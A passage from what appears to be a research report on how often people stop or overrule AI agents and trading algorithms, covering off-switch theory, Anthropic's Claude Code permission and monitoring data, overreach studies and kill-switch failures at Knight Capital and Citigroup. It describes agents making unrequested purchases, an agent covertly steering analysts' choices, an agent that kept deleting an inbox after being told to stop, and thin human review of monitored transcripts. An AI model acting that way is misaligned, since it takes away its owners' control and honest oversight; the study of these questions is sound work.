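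Their result depends on the human being the robot's only source of information about *U*. If the robot could learn from other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. A shopping agent with years of purchase records has such a source. The game also assumes that the robot aims only at its owner's benefit, which may not be true of commercial agents.

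### Threats that are rarely carried out

An agent's provider may have interests of its own, such as a commission on certain products, but the prospect of losing the customer may keep it from acting on them. Political scientists call this kind of influence the law of anticipated reactions, which Carl Friedrich formulated in the 1930s. His example was the British Foreign Office. A senior official there, Sir Eyre Crowe, could think of only one case in which public opinion had forced the office to change its policy, a dispute over Venezuela. Crowe concluded that the public had little influence. Friedrich replied that officials discussed almost every day how the public and Parliament would react, and avoided policies that they would have had to reverse.

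Friedrich's rule relies on at least one reversal, which he took as a sign of much wider influence. It therefore gives less support to someone who sees no overrides and concludes that the threat of one must be working.

The same dispute arose over the United States Congress and the agencies it is supposed to oversee. Congress seldom investigated regulatory agencies or held hearings on them, and many scholars concluded that the agencies did as they liked. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, argued that the same facts were consistent with Congress controlling the agencies. If Congress rewards obedient agencies through their budgets and keeps hearings as a "club behind the door", it will seldom need to hold hearings when the threat is effective. They looked for other evidence because the rarity of hearings couldn't show which view was right.

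They chose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law and had a reputation in the late 1970s for being out of control. Their full study, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), tested the two views against each other. It measured how much the senators on the FTC's oversight subcommittee favoured consumer activism, using ratings by Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, and compared these with the kinds of cases the FTC brought from 1964 to 1976. When the ratings were higher, a larger share of the cases concerned truth in lending, a newer consumer cause, and a smaller share came under an older law that protected small businesses.

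Nearly all the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the average for the full Senate fell only from 46 to 38. In 1979 the Senate held hostile hearings on the FTC, and over the next two years Congress halted some of its best-known investigations. Weingast and Moran concluded that the new members were reversing their predecessors' policies, which the commission had been following faithfully. On this reading, the sanctions became visible because the subcommittee's preferences had changed.

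The political scientist Terry Moe criticised this work in 1987. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, an archived set of graduate students' notes, he objected that such theories assume Congress is in control and illustrate how that control might work, without giving a reason to expect it. He also thought the sanctions were weak. For example, Congress finds it hard to pass new laws, and cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too little makes the problem worse. President Nixon had appointed two FTC chairmen in a row who turned the commission into an activist agency, so the link between senators' ratings and its cases might have had another cause.

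Under the deterrence reading, frequent sanctions mean Congress is actively in control, and rare ones mean the threat is working. Because this reading fits any rate of sanctions, no particular rate supports it. Weingast and Moran accepted this about hearings, which is why they turned to the caseload. Moe objected partly to how they interpreted the caseload.

A better theory would predict when sanctions will be common. *Congressional Oversight Hearings and Policy Control* (McGrath 2013) starts from a model in which investigations take Congress time and effort. A committee should not investigate an agency that wants the same policies. Once they disagree enough to justify the time and effort, hearings should become more frequent as the disagreement grows and as committees gain expertise that makes investigating easier. McGrath tested this on the hearings of 40 standing committees from 1947 to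 2006 and reports that the results support it.

Game theorists use a model called an inspection game that can similarly put numbers on the deterrence of an agent's provider. Suppose the provider earns a $1 commission whenever its agent buys an unwanted $9 air freshener, and loses $60 in future fees if the owner catches it and revokes the mandate. As before, checking costs the owner 50 cents. The provider would never push the air freshener if he always checked, so checking would not be worth the 50 cents, but if he never checked, the provider would push it every time and checking would be worth it.

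The game settles where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour. The owner checks one order in 60, just often enough for the expected penalty to equal the $1 commission. The provider pushes the air freshener in one order in 18, which makes *pL* exactly 50 cents. The owner therefore catches it in one order in 1,080, or 0.09%. Without the threat, every order would include an air freshener, so the threat prevents 17 in every 18. But the same 0.09% could come from an honest agent that errs once in a thousand orders and an owner who catches nearly every error.

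Evidence for deterrence would have to come from something other than the override rate, such as a comparison between customers who can leave at any time and customers who have paid for a year in advance. If the same agent bought worse products for customers who couldn't leave, the threat of revocation was probably protecting the customers who could. If there was no difference, the provider might have built a good agent, or nobody in either group might have been paying attention.

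### High rates

McGrath's model also suggests why owners exercising active control may override more orders even when nothing has gone wrong. If a shop adds a large photograph and a "cancel" button to each notice, checking becomes easier, and owners will probably stop more orders even though the agent is no worse. A newly married owner might cancel several orders because his household now wants different things.

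A high override rate can also come from a bad agent, and then it matters how many errors still get through. If 21% of orders are divergent and owners catch 95% of them, the override rate is about 20%, and about 1% of all orders are unwanted but go through. If 60% are divergent and owners catch a third, the override rate is also 20%, but 40% of all orders are unwanted and go through. The second group of owners intervenes as often but has much less control over what it buys, and would probably do better to revoke its mandates.

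The agent may also be reliable and the owner distrustful. If the agent diverges on 1% of orders, and the owner catches 95% of those divergences but mistakenly overrides another 19% of orders, the override rate is again about 20%. Tomašev and colleagues note that trust in automation can be fragile and that people withdraw it quickly after an unexpected error. After the drum of detergent arrived, the household owner might have cancelled every large order for a month, including ones he needed.

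Such caution can be reasonable. A user who can't tell whether a $500 order is right may sensibly cancel it if cancelling means only a day's delay, even if the order later turns out to have been good. What they do next can help distinguish distrust of the agent from disagreement with its choice. If they cancel a pack of dishwasher tablets and buy the same pack at the same price the next day, they probably had no objection to the agent's choice.

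## How often do people stop or overrule AI agents?

Forter counts the orders that agents place, and Charles Schwab counts the transfers it blocks, but neither figure measures how often owners stop an agent. The AI company Anthropic has published more relevant data about Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users can refuse permission for a single command, reject a plan before work starts, or interrupt the agent while it works. The rates of these decisions range from 3% to 39%, mainly because each has a different denominator.

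### Interruptions by new and experienced users

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when Claude Code begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. People who have used the agent for around ten sessions interrupt 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without any approvals more often, more than 40% of the time by 750 sessions compared with about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions.

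Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each action in advance and so rarely have to interrupt one, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The technology site The Decoder, however, concluded from the same data that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate rises with experience by only four percentage points, though this nearly doubles it.

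Experienced users could interrupt more turns without paying closer attention if they give the agent longer jobs, because each turn then leaves more time to interrupt. Someone with a constant 5% chance of interrupting in any minute would interrupt 5% of one-minute turns and 9.75% of two-minute turns. Measuring interruptions per minute of work would help show whether users are paying closer attention or the turns are longer. Refusals at a permission prompt don't count as interruptions, and new users see more prompts. People might therefore stop the agent less often overall as they gain experience, even though they interrupt it more.

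Many interruptions have little to do with mistakes. Anthropic had its Claude model classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much. Other interruptions came from users who already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they correct the agent or supply missing context in only about 3% of turns.

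Claude Code also stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, which is consistent with the off-switch game's result for an uncertain agent. The interruption rate therefore leaves out some of the control that people have over Claude Code.

Anthropic's internal figures fit the benign explanation for falling overrides fairly well. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. But these conditions are unusually favourable, because the users work for the company that builds the agent and programmers can often test code by running it. It is harder to check whether a household needed as much detergent as an agent bought.

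Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, which suggests step-by-step supervision becomes less practical as tasks get more complex. Claude made these classifications too, without information on whether a person checked the work later.

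Nearly half of the actions involved software, while finance and e-commerce each made up at most a few percent. One group of actions, cryptocurrency trades made for profit, had an average autonomy score of 7.7 out of 10, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether the agents had traded real money.

### What users refuse when the agent asks

Permission prompts have a clearer denominator, because the user can refuse each one. Users approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval.

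One reason for the difference may be that a plan describes what the user will get, while a prompt often concerns one technical step among dozens or hundreds. The household owner might have strong opinions about a shopping list but little interest in confirming each item on it. This gives some support to the view that people can keep control by setting policy and leaving the details to an agent. However, a user who rejects a plan may only want a small revision, and the 39% figure doesn't measure the share of bad plans that users catch.

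The 97% approval rate excludes actions that users had already exempted from review. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If people mostly exempt commands they consider harmless, the actions they still review should deserve more attention than average, yet they approve nearly all of them.

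Anthropic infers that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. We can't tell from the approval rate alone how many users approve by reflex.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Participants said their decisions about permissions depend on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fits the task, how well they know the agent and where it is running. They also said trust and time pressure affect how closely they look. These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and someone who approves by reflex may not remember doing so. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue.

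### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch something they should refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

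Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the planted command. About 17% refused it when it appeared early in the session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people. The drop may reflect fatigue, but testers whose sessions reached 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve from the start.

The 13.6% may be too high or too low for ordinary use. The testers were probably less careful because they had no code of their own to lose, but people who know they are being assessed may pay more attention than they would alone at home.

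The 13.6% figure also can't be combined with the 3% refusal rate from ordinary use. If users caught 13.6% of bad commands and never refused a good one, a 3% refusal rate would mean that 22% of commands were bad. Few people would use an agent that proposed dangerous commands that often. More likely, people refuse commands for ordinary reasons, such as preferring another method, and they may notice a command they dislike more easily than a rare dangerous one.

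The company was arguing for its own product, auto mode, which it made the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14. Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that checks each action and blocks any it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%, if working together had not changed the decisions of either.

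This is strong evidence that the testers added little protection against this kind of command, but weaker evidence about choices that depend on what a particular person wants. A classifier can recognise a command that deletes a database, but it can't take into account that a household has run out of storage space unless somebody provides that information.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real use that its safety system had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

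Removing the prompts also removes human decisions that could be counted. The classifier blocks actions without a person deciding, just as the payment system did when it declined the household agent's $25 order. Gusto, a company whose engineers use auto mode, reports that the classifier blocks something in about 10% of sessions, but that figure doesn't measure how often people overrule the agent.

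Users of auto mode mainly face a decision when the classifier has blocked an action and the agent asks them to allow it, or when repeated blocks return the system to manual approval. They will see far fewer requests, and those requests will be more doubtful. Their refusal rate could therefore rise well above 3% even if they are no more attentive and make only a fraction of the decisions they used to make. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. If OpenAI replaced the face scan in its wallet with a similar check, shoppers' refusal rates before and after the change would not be comparable either.

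### Unrequested purchases in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people more like the household owner. (This is Ting Yan, not the first author of *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*.) The 113 participants were US residents who didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and personal tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required by the tasks and 7 were "overreaches" nobody requested, including two purchases.

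The participants used one of three permission designs:

- In the first group, 34 people approved or refused every action.
- In the second, a model let eight of the required actions through and asked 44 people about the other ten, including all the overreaches.
- In the third, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

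The table gives results for the two purchases and for all seven overreaches. For the purchases, the third column includes only people whose rule was "ask", because nobody else in that group saw a prompt.

| | Approve every action | Model asks about some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused $12 travel insurance | 22 of 34 | 22 of 44 | 12 of 31 |
| Refused $25 airport lounge pass | 23 of 34 | 27 of 44 | 12 of 31 |
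| Share of purchase prompts refused | 66% | 56% | 39% |
| Share of all overreaches blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of overreaches. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved every action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). The difference from the second group was 14.5 points, but it was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The results for purchases alone are based on two items and small groups, so the exact percentages don't mean much.

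Most of the rules put the decision off until the agent reached that point. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. They personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaches that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically. The 31 people who chose "ask" for money approved 38 of 62 unrequested purchases, with two purchases per person. Across all participants, between 54% and 66% of the unrequested purchases went through, depending on whether the other four people had chosen "never" or "allow".

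Yan couldn't establish why people who had chosen "ask" approved more often than the others. They may have felt protected by the rule they had set, but people who choose "ask" may also differ from those who choose "never". Participants who joined late all went into the group with its own rules, though the result was similar among those originally assigned at random. The money was also imaginary, and people might check a $25 charge on their own card more carefully.

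An agent can also overreach without diverging from what the person wants. At least 84% of respondents in every group approved of the agent's unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of it. Someone could also want travel insurance without having thought to ask for it.

Comparing people's decisions with their earlier answers partly gets around this problem. Before the simulated day, participants said whether they would want the assistant to take certain actions automatically, ask first or never take them. In the group with its own rules, participants were prompted 56 times about an action they had said the assistant should never take, and they approved it 24 times (43%). People's advance answers about delegation are therefore a poor guide to what they will let an agent do. Participants also reported a strong sense of control under all three designs, including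 the one that protected them least.

The people who approved every action caught 60% of overreaches, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's coding testers caught. The approvers had only 18 decisions to make, in plain language, and seven involved overreaches. Anthropic's testers faced a single dangerous command among many routine technical ones. The number of prompts or the rarity of bad ones might explain much of the gap.

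The group that had to approve every action refused 60% of the seven overreaches and about 6% of the 11 required actions, for an overall override rate of about 27%. An agent that overreaches in 39% of its actions should be refused far more often than a good commercial one, so this rate does not predict how often people would overrule an agent doing household shopping.

Yan suggests that a permission system could detect repeated approvals, such as those for messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrower "allow" rule for the user to confirm. This would reduce prompts, but Salerno and colleagues' warning applies. If the approvals came from fatigue, the new rule would make them permanent, and the user might confirm the rule out of fatigue too.

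### When the agent changes its owner's mind

An owner may examine a choice carefully and still pick the option the agent favours. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option that their AI agent covertly favoured. The trial is *Who's Aligned to Whom?* by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin (Anthropic, October 2026).

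Fifty professional analysts with experience in causal inference (the study of cause and effect in data) used Claude Code to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. Before making a recommendation, each had to choose four times between two reasonable methods. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* gives the example of measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost.

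A coin toss decided which method the agent favoured, and the analysts didn't know it had a preference. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the agent had to argue for that method without misrepresenting the data, and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

Because of the coin toss, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that agreement ranged from 81% on which farms the estimate should cover to 92% on how to measure productivity. Analysts who had stated a view before hearing the agent's case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them, but only 6% of the time when it agreed.

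If we treat an analyst's first opinion as what he really wanted, he held to it against the agent in only 40% of cases. But both methods were reasonable, and someone who changes his mind after a good argument hasn't lost control. Yet once the agent has persuaded him, he would no longer reject its choice, so the divergence and the override both disappear. A shopping agent that explains why the more expensive detergent is better value could lower its owner's override rate in this way, whether or not the explanation is sound.

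When explaining their choices, 77% of the analysts used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced these analysts about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role. Asking owners whether they feel in charge would probably not reveal this kind of influence.

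The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. By then the analysts had numerical results and a threshold that the programme had to meet. This fixed criterion may have protected the decision somewhat, as a price cap protects a purchase. However, the agent could already have influenced the methods that produced the results.

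UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes that the trial covered only one task and that the researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences. Ordinary agents may have weaker ones. The agent's help also didn't necessarily make the work worse. Only three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without it. Those 11 had less experience on average, so the agent can't explain all of the difference.

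### Orders to stop that came too late or had no effect

Sometimes a person notices the problem and tries to intervene, but the agent keeps going. Yan cites a Fast Company report about Meta's AI safety director, who had told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to.

Her order to stop would appear as an override in a record of her instructions, but not in a record of what happened to the messages. Her catch rate would also depend on whether a stop has to work to count. Her order had no effect because it was just another message to the agent, and nothing outside the agent enforced it. An owner who tells a shopping agent to stop buying, but doesn't withdraw its card token, is also relying on the agent to obey.

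AI companies that supervise their own agents have published some figures on how long it takes to stop one. In a September 2026 incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. The override latency, measured from the agent's action, was up to about two hours and 48 minutes. Most of that came after the review began, but the published times don't separate how long the reviewer took to decide from how long the system took to stop.

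People at these companies see very little of what the agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and that staff review about 50 of them. They estimate the total at 50 to 100 million transcripts, so a person looks at no more than about one in a million. Even if the reviewers stopped everything they saw, the human override rate across all activity would be close to zero. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, staff would need about two years to read them at the usual pace, although they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

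## How often are trading algorithms switched off by hand?

Banks and brokers have let software trade with their money for decades, and since January 2018 the European Union has required them to be able to stop it immediately. The EU guidance on these "kill switches" doesn't include a count of how often people use them, and interviews with British practitioners didn't produce one either. More is known about individual failures, because regulators have reconstructed how long people took to stop systems that were placing unwanted orders.

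### What a kill switch stops

A trading algorithm often receives one large order (the parent) and splits it into many small ones (the children), which it sends to exchanges over minutes or hours. A kill switch cancels the children still waiting on an exchange and stops the algorithm from sending more. It doesn't reverse completed trades, so someone still has to unwind those positions, perhaps at a large loss.

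Stopping an algorithm can also be risky. Suppose it is buying $10 million of one company's shares and selling $10 million of another's, so that a general fall in the market would cost the firm little. If somebody stops it when it has finished buying but sold only half, the firm is left with $5 million more exposure to the market than it planned. A trader who isn't sure anything is wrong therefore has a reason to hesitate.

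Article 12 of an EU regulation known as RTS 6, which the UK kept after Brexit, requires firms to have a kill switch. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) explained the requirement in *Kill functionality* (2017). In an emergency, a firm must be able to withdraw any or all of its outstanding orders immediately, from any or all trading venues. It can use several switches and staff procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders or any subset of them.

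A companion regulation, RTS 7, puts a matching duty on exchanges and other venues. They must be able to cancel a member's open orders, for example when the member's systems fail and the member asks for help.

American law relies more on blocking bad orders in advance. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct market access to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but in its first case under the rule, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC also criticised the broker for giving its staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

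### Who counts the stops

Many stops in algorithmic trading involve no human decision. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) lists five automatic controls that firms should apply to orders before sending them:

- price collars, which reject an order whose price is outside a set range
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume for each order
- a limit on the number of messages sent to a venue
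- throttles, which stop a strategy that has repeated itself too many times

When these caps reject an order, no person has overridden it. Exchanges also pause trading in a share whose price moves too sharply, which stops everybody's algorithms from trading it, including those working properly.

Firms divide their own controls into hard blocks, which a trader can't get past, and soft blocks, which a trader can dismiss. The industry calls dismissing a soft block an "override". This is nearly the opposite of overriding an AI agent, because the person is letting an order through. Anyone comparing override counts from a trading firm with those from a shopping app would have to check which kind of override each count records.

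The briefing followed a 2024 exercise in which ESMA and national supervisors examined these controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but set and managed them differently, and not always robustly. ESMA now expects firms to record how often their controls trigger over a set period, and to use the figures when they review their limits. This guidance isn't binding, and ESMA doesn't ask firms to publish the figures. ESMA also sets no similar expectation for the kill switch, which it treats as one of several possible responses to an alert.

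A firm that followed the guidance would therefore know how often its price collars worked, but not necessarily how often a trader stopped an algorithm by hand. A burst of cancelled orders wouldn't show the exchange that a person was responsible, because algorithms cancel orders all the time. A supervisor could ask the firm what happened, but the public would probably hear of it only if the case led to a penalty.

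Even with complete records, the switch-off rate would depend on how each firm counts its algorithms. If a firm runs 200 algorithms for 250 trading days, which makes 50,000 algorithm-days, and its staff switch off two algorithms in that time, the rate is 0.004% per algorithm-day. ESMA warns that one firm may treat its trading in many shares and venues as a single strategy, while another claims to have thousands.

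### Interviews with practitioners

Culley interviewed 19 people in the spring and summer of 2021 for *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*. MiFID II is the EU law that includes RTS 6. Thirteen of the interviewees were senior staff at investment firms, three were regulators, and the other three specialised in surveillance or algorithmic trading.

Several people said their firms had a kill switch. Some meant a chain of people who would step in, and others meant part of the automated system. One said their firm had no kill switch as such because it didn't trade on its own account.

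RTS 6 requires firms to give compliance staff direct or indirect access to the kill switch, yet this access never came up in Culley's interviews. Culley thinks this might mean that neither the interviewees nor their firms had ever needed to use a kill switch, even in a test. The interviewees may also have avoided the subject to protect their firms' reputations. Culley recruited them through professional contacts and let the conversations run freely, so their silence is weak evidence for either explanation.

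If kill switches are rarely used, there could be good reasons. One interviewee said the industry had moved towards people intervening early, instead of keeping the kill switch as a last resort. A trader who pauses an algorithm after its first odd trade won't need to kill it later, so a count of kills would miss much of the human control. A surveillance expert had the impression that sudden price spikes had become less common, mainly because the algorithms were better coded.

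A senior compliance professional said that very few people outside trading and development would understand, even in basic terms, what each algorithm did. The surveillance expert had worked on algorithmic compliance for much of their career but couldn't read code. Such people may be allowed to stop a system, but they have to rely on the traders they supervise to tell them whether it needs stopping. One of the regulators doubted that the authorities would notice a problem quickly enough to operate a kill switch of their own.

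### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. In late July 2012 it installed new code on its order router, which ran on eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending child orders when the parent order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the code that kept count and never retested the rest of the function. The new code reused a setting that had once activated the old function.

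At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began e-mailing staff about an error in the router. It sent 97 messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, customer orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server, which kept sending child orders long after the parent orders had been filled.

Senior staff noticed at the opening that large positions were building up in one of the firm's accounts. The account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. During the search, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function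 on those servers too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, the router had made more than 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders. It had bought a net $3.5 billion of some shares and sold a net $3.15 billion of others. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

Knight's staff seem to have noticed almost as soon as the market opened that something was wrong, and they spent most of the 45 minutes trying to find out what. They could have disconnected the router without knowing the cause, but Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and nobody had told the technology team when to disconnect a system. The SEC order doesn't record when somebody decided to stop, so we can't tell how long it took to carry out that decision.

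An automatic limit could have blocked the orders much sooner. The account had a $2 million position limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could block an order. The monitoring tool didn't display the limit, so whoever was watching had to remember it. ESMA now expects firms to check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which Knight's router didn't do.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket, 2 May 2022

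Almost ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader mistakenly entered 58 million as the number of share index units instead of the dollar amount, creating 349 orders worth $444 billion.

Several fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader checked only one, which multiplied the number of units by the price of the index. The price feed was down that morning, so the system had used −1 as the price. The trader expected 58 million, so the −58 million on the screen looked right.

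Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million over its trading controls. The times below come from the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors in-house algorithmic orders goes on leave and hands over to another desk. |
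| 08:54 | The trader starts entering the basket. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, of which 18 are visible without scrolling. The trader dismisses all the soft blocks at once and then confirms the order. |
| 08:56:40 | The first of 284 orders reach the trading algorithm. Within six seconds the monitoring desk has 284 alerts, which it doesn't escalate. |
| 09:07 | The trader looks at a risk screen and sees an unexpected $800 million short position, growing quickly. |
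| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders. |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team e-mails the monitoring desk about the orders. |

By 09:10:30 the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% within five minutes of the basket starting to trade. Citigroup lost $48 million.

The override latency was 13 minutes and 50 seconds from the moment the orders reached the algorithm. The trader noticed a problem only after more than ten minutes, because of a check on whether a junior colleague had booked a different entry correctly. The cancellation took effect three and a half minutes later. In that time the trader had to find the mistake and then needed several attempts to cancel, but the notices don't give the time for each.

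The trader could cancel the basket without asking anyone. While the market fell, the staff who monitored trading for such errors called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. They did not learn that Citigroup was involved until a senior manager told them, after the trader had cancelled the basket.

The automatic controls stopped far more than the trader did. Hard blocks removed 58 of the 349 orders, the trading system rejected another seven, and its controls later suspended 242. These 307 orders made up about 94% of the basket's value, although the algorithm had already sold some of the shares in the suspended orders. If each stopped order counts as one stop and the trader's cancellation counts as another, the trader made 1 of the 308 stops, or 0.3%. But that cancellation covered the 42 orders that were still active, worth $24.6 billion, which the algorithm would otherwise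 have kept selling.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all 349 orders before any traded. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013. The London desk had only a soft block on basket value, which the trader dismissed along with the other soft blocks. ESMA now recommends that dismissing a soft block take some effort, such as entering the details of the order again. That might have helped here by giving the trader another chance to see which field the 58 million was in.

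### Late stops and harmful ones

These two cases probably make human intervention look slower than it usually is, because regulators investigate stops that came too late. If a trader at another bank stops an algorithm within ten seconds, nobody outside the bank is likely to hear about it. Knight was the SEC's first enforcement action under its rule, and Citigroup was the PRA's first under its own rules on algorithmic trading, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it.

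Not every intervention helps. The PRA describes an earlier incident at Citigroup, in May 2018, when a client wanted the bank to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff on the monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent it again. They didn't see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. Citigroup therefore bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, which pushed up the price. It lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

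If the staff had left the exchange's block alone, there would have been no loss of this kind. Their decision would still count as a human intervention in any data set that didn't record what happened next, as would the removal of working code at Knight.

### What carries over to spending agents

A legal duty to have a kill switch is evidence that a firm can stop its software, but not that anyone does so when it matters. The same would be true of a law that gave every owner of a shopping agent a working "cancel" button.

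The trading rules still give firms more control than many owners of AI agents have. ESMA expects a firm that trades with another company's algorithm to be able to suspend or end that trading without the company's consent or help. An owner who signs an AP2 mandate has to ask the agent itself to stop, unless he can block the card or wallet it uses.

Speed also matters less for a household than for a bank. An owner who takes ten minutes to notice that an agent has ordered a drum of detergent can usually still cancel the order. A company whose agents place thousands of orders an hour is more like a trading firm, because much of the stopping would have to be automatic. People would then control the agents mainly by setting the limits, so it would be worth recording who changes those limits and why.

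Citigroup's limits show how this can go wrong. One control suspended trading in a share whose price had moved by more than a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. The control suspended only eight of the orders in the mistaken basket. The PRA also found that between January 2020 and February 2021 traders in another part of the business had changed a limit on order value 985 times without the approval the bank's policy required. That is about 70 times a month, though the total doesn't show how many changes raised the limit.

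The forgotten threshold resembles the gradual loosening of limits you would expect if Kulveit and colleagues are right, although Citigroup had an ordinary reason for the original change. Citigroup's response fits the opposing view better, because the bank returned the threshold to 5% four days after the incident.

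## How often do businesses overrule automated bidding, ordering and pricing?

Managers often overrule pricing software. At the fashion chain Zara, they rejected 39% of recommended clearance prices in countries where the company owned the shops and 54% in countries where franchises ran them. In nine European hotels, managers who changed a room price chose something other than the recommended price in 16% to 34% of cases, depending on the sample. These overrides don't reliably improve profits. In advertising, software bids in auctions too fast for anyone to review the bids, so advertisers control it through limits, and the platform can change how those limits work.

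### What an advertiser still decides

Google auctions search ads each time somebody searches. With Smart Bidding, its automated bidding system, an advertiser sets a goal and a budget, and the software chooses each bid. One common goal is a target CPA (cost per acquisition), the average amount the advertiser wants to pay for a sale or other result.

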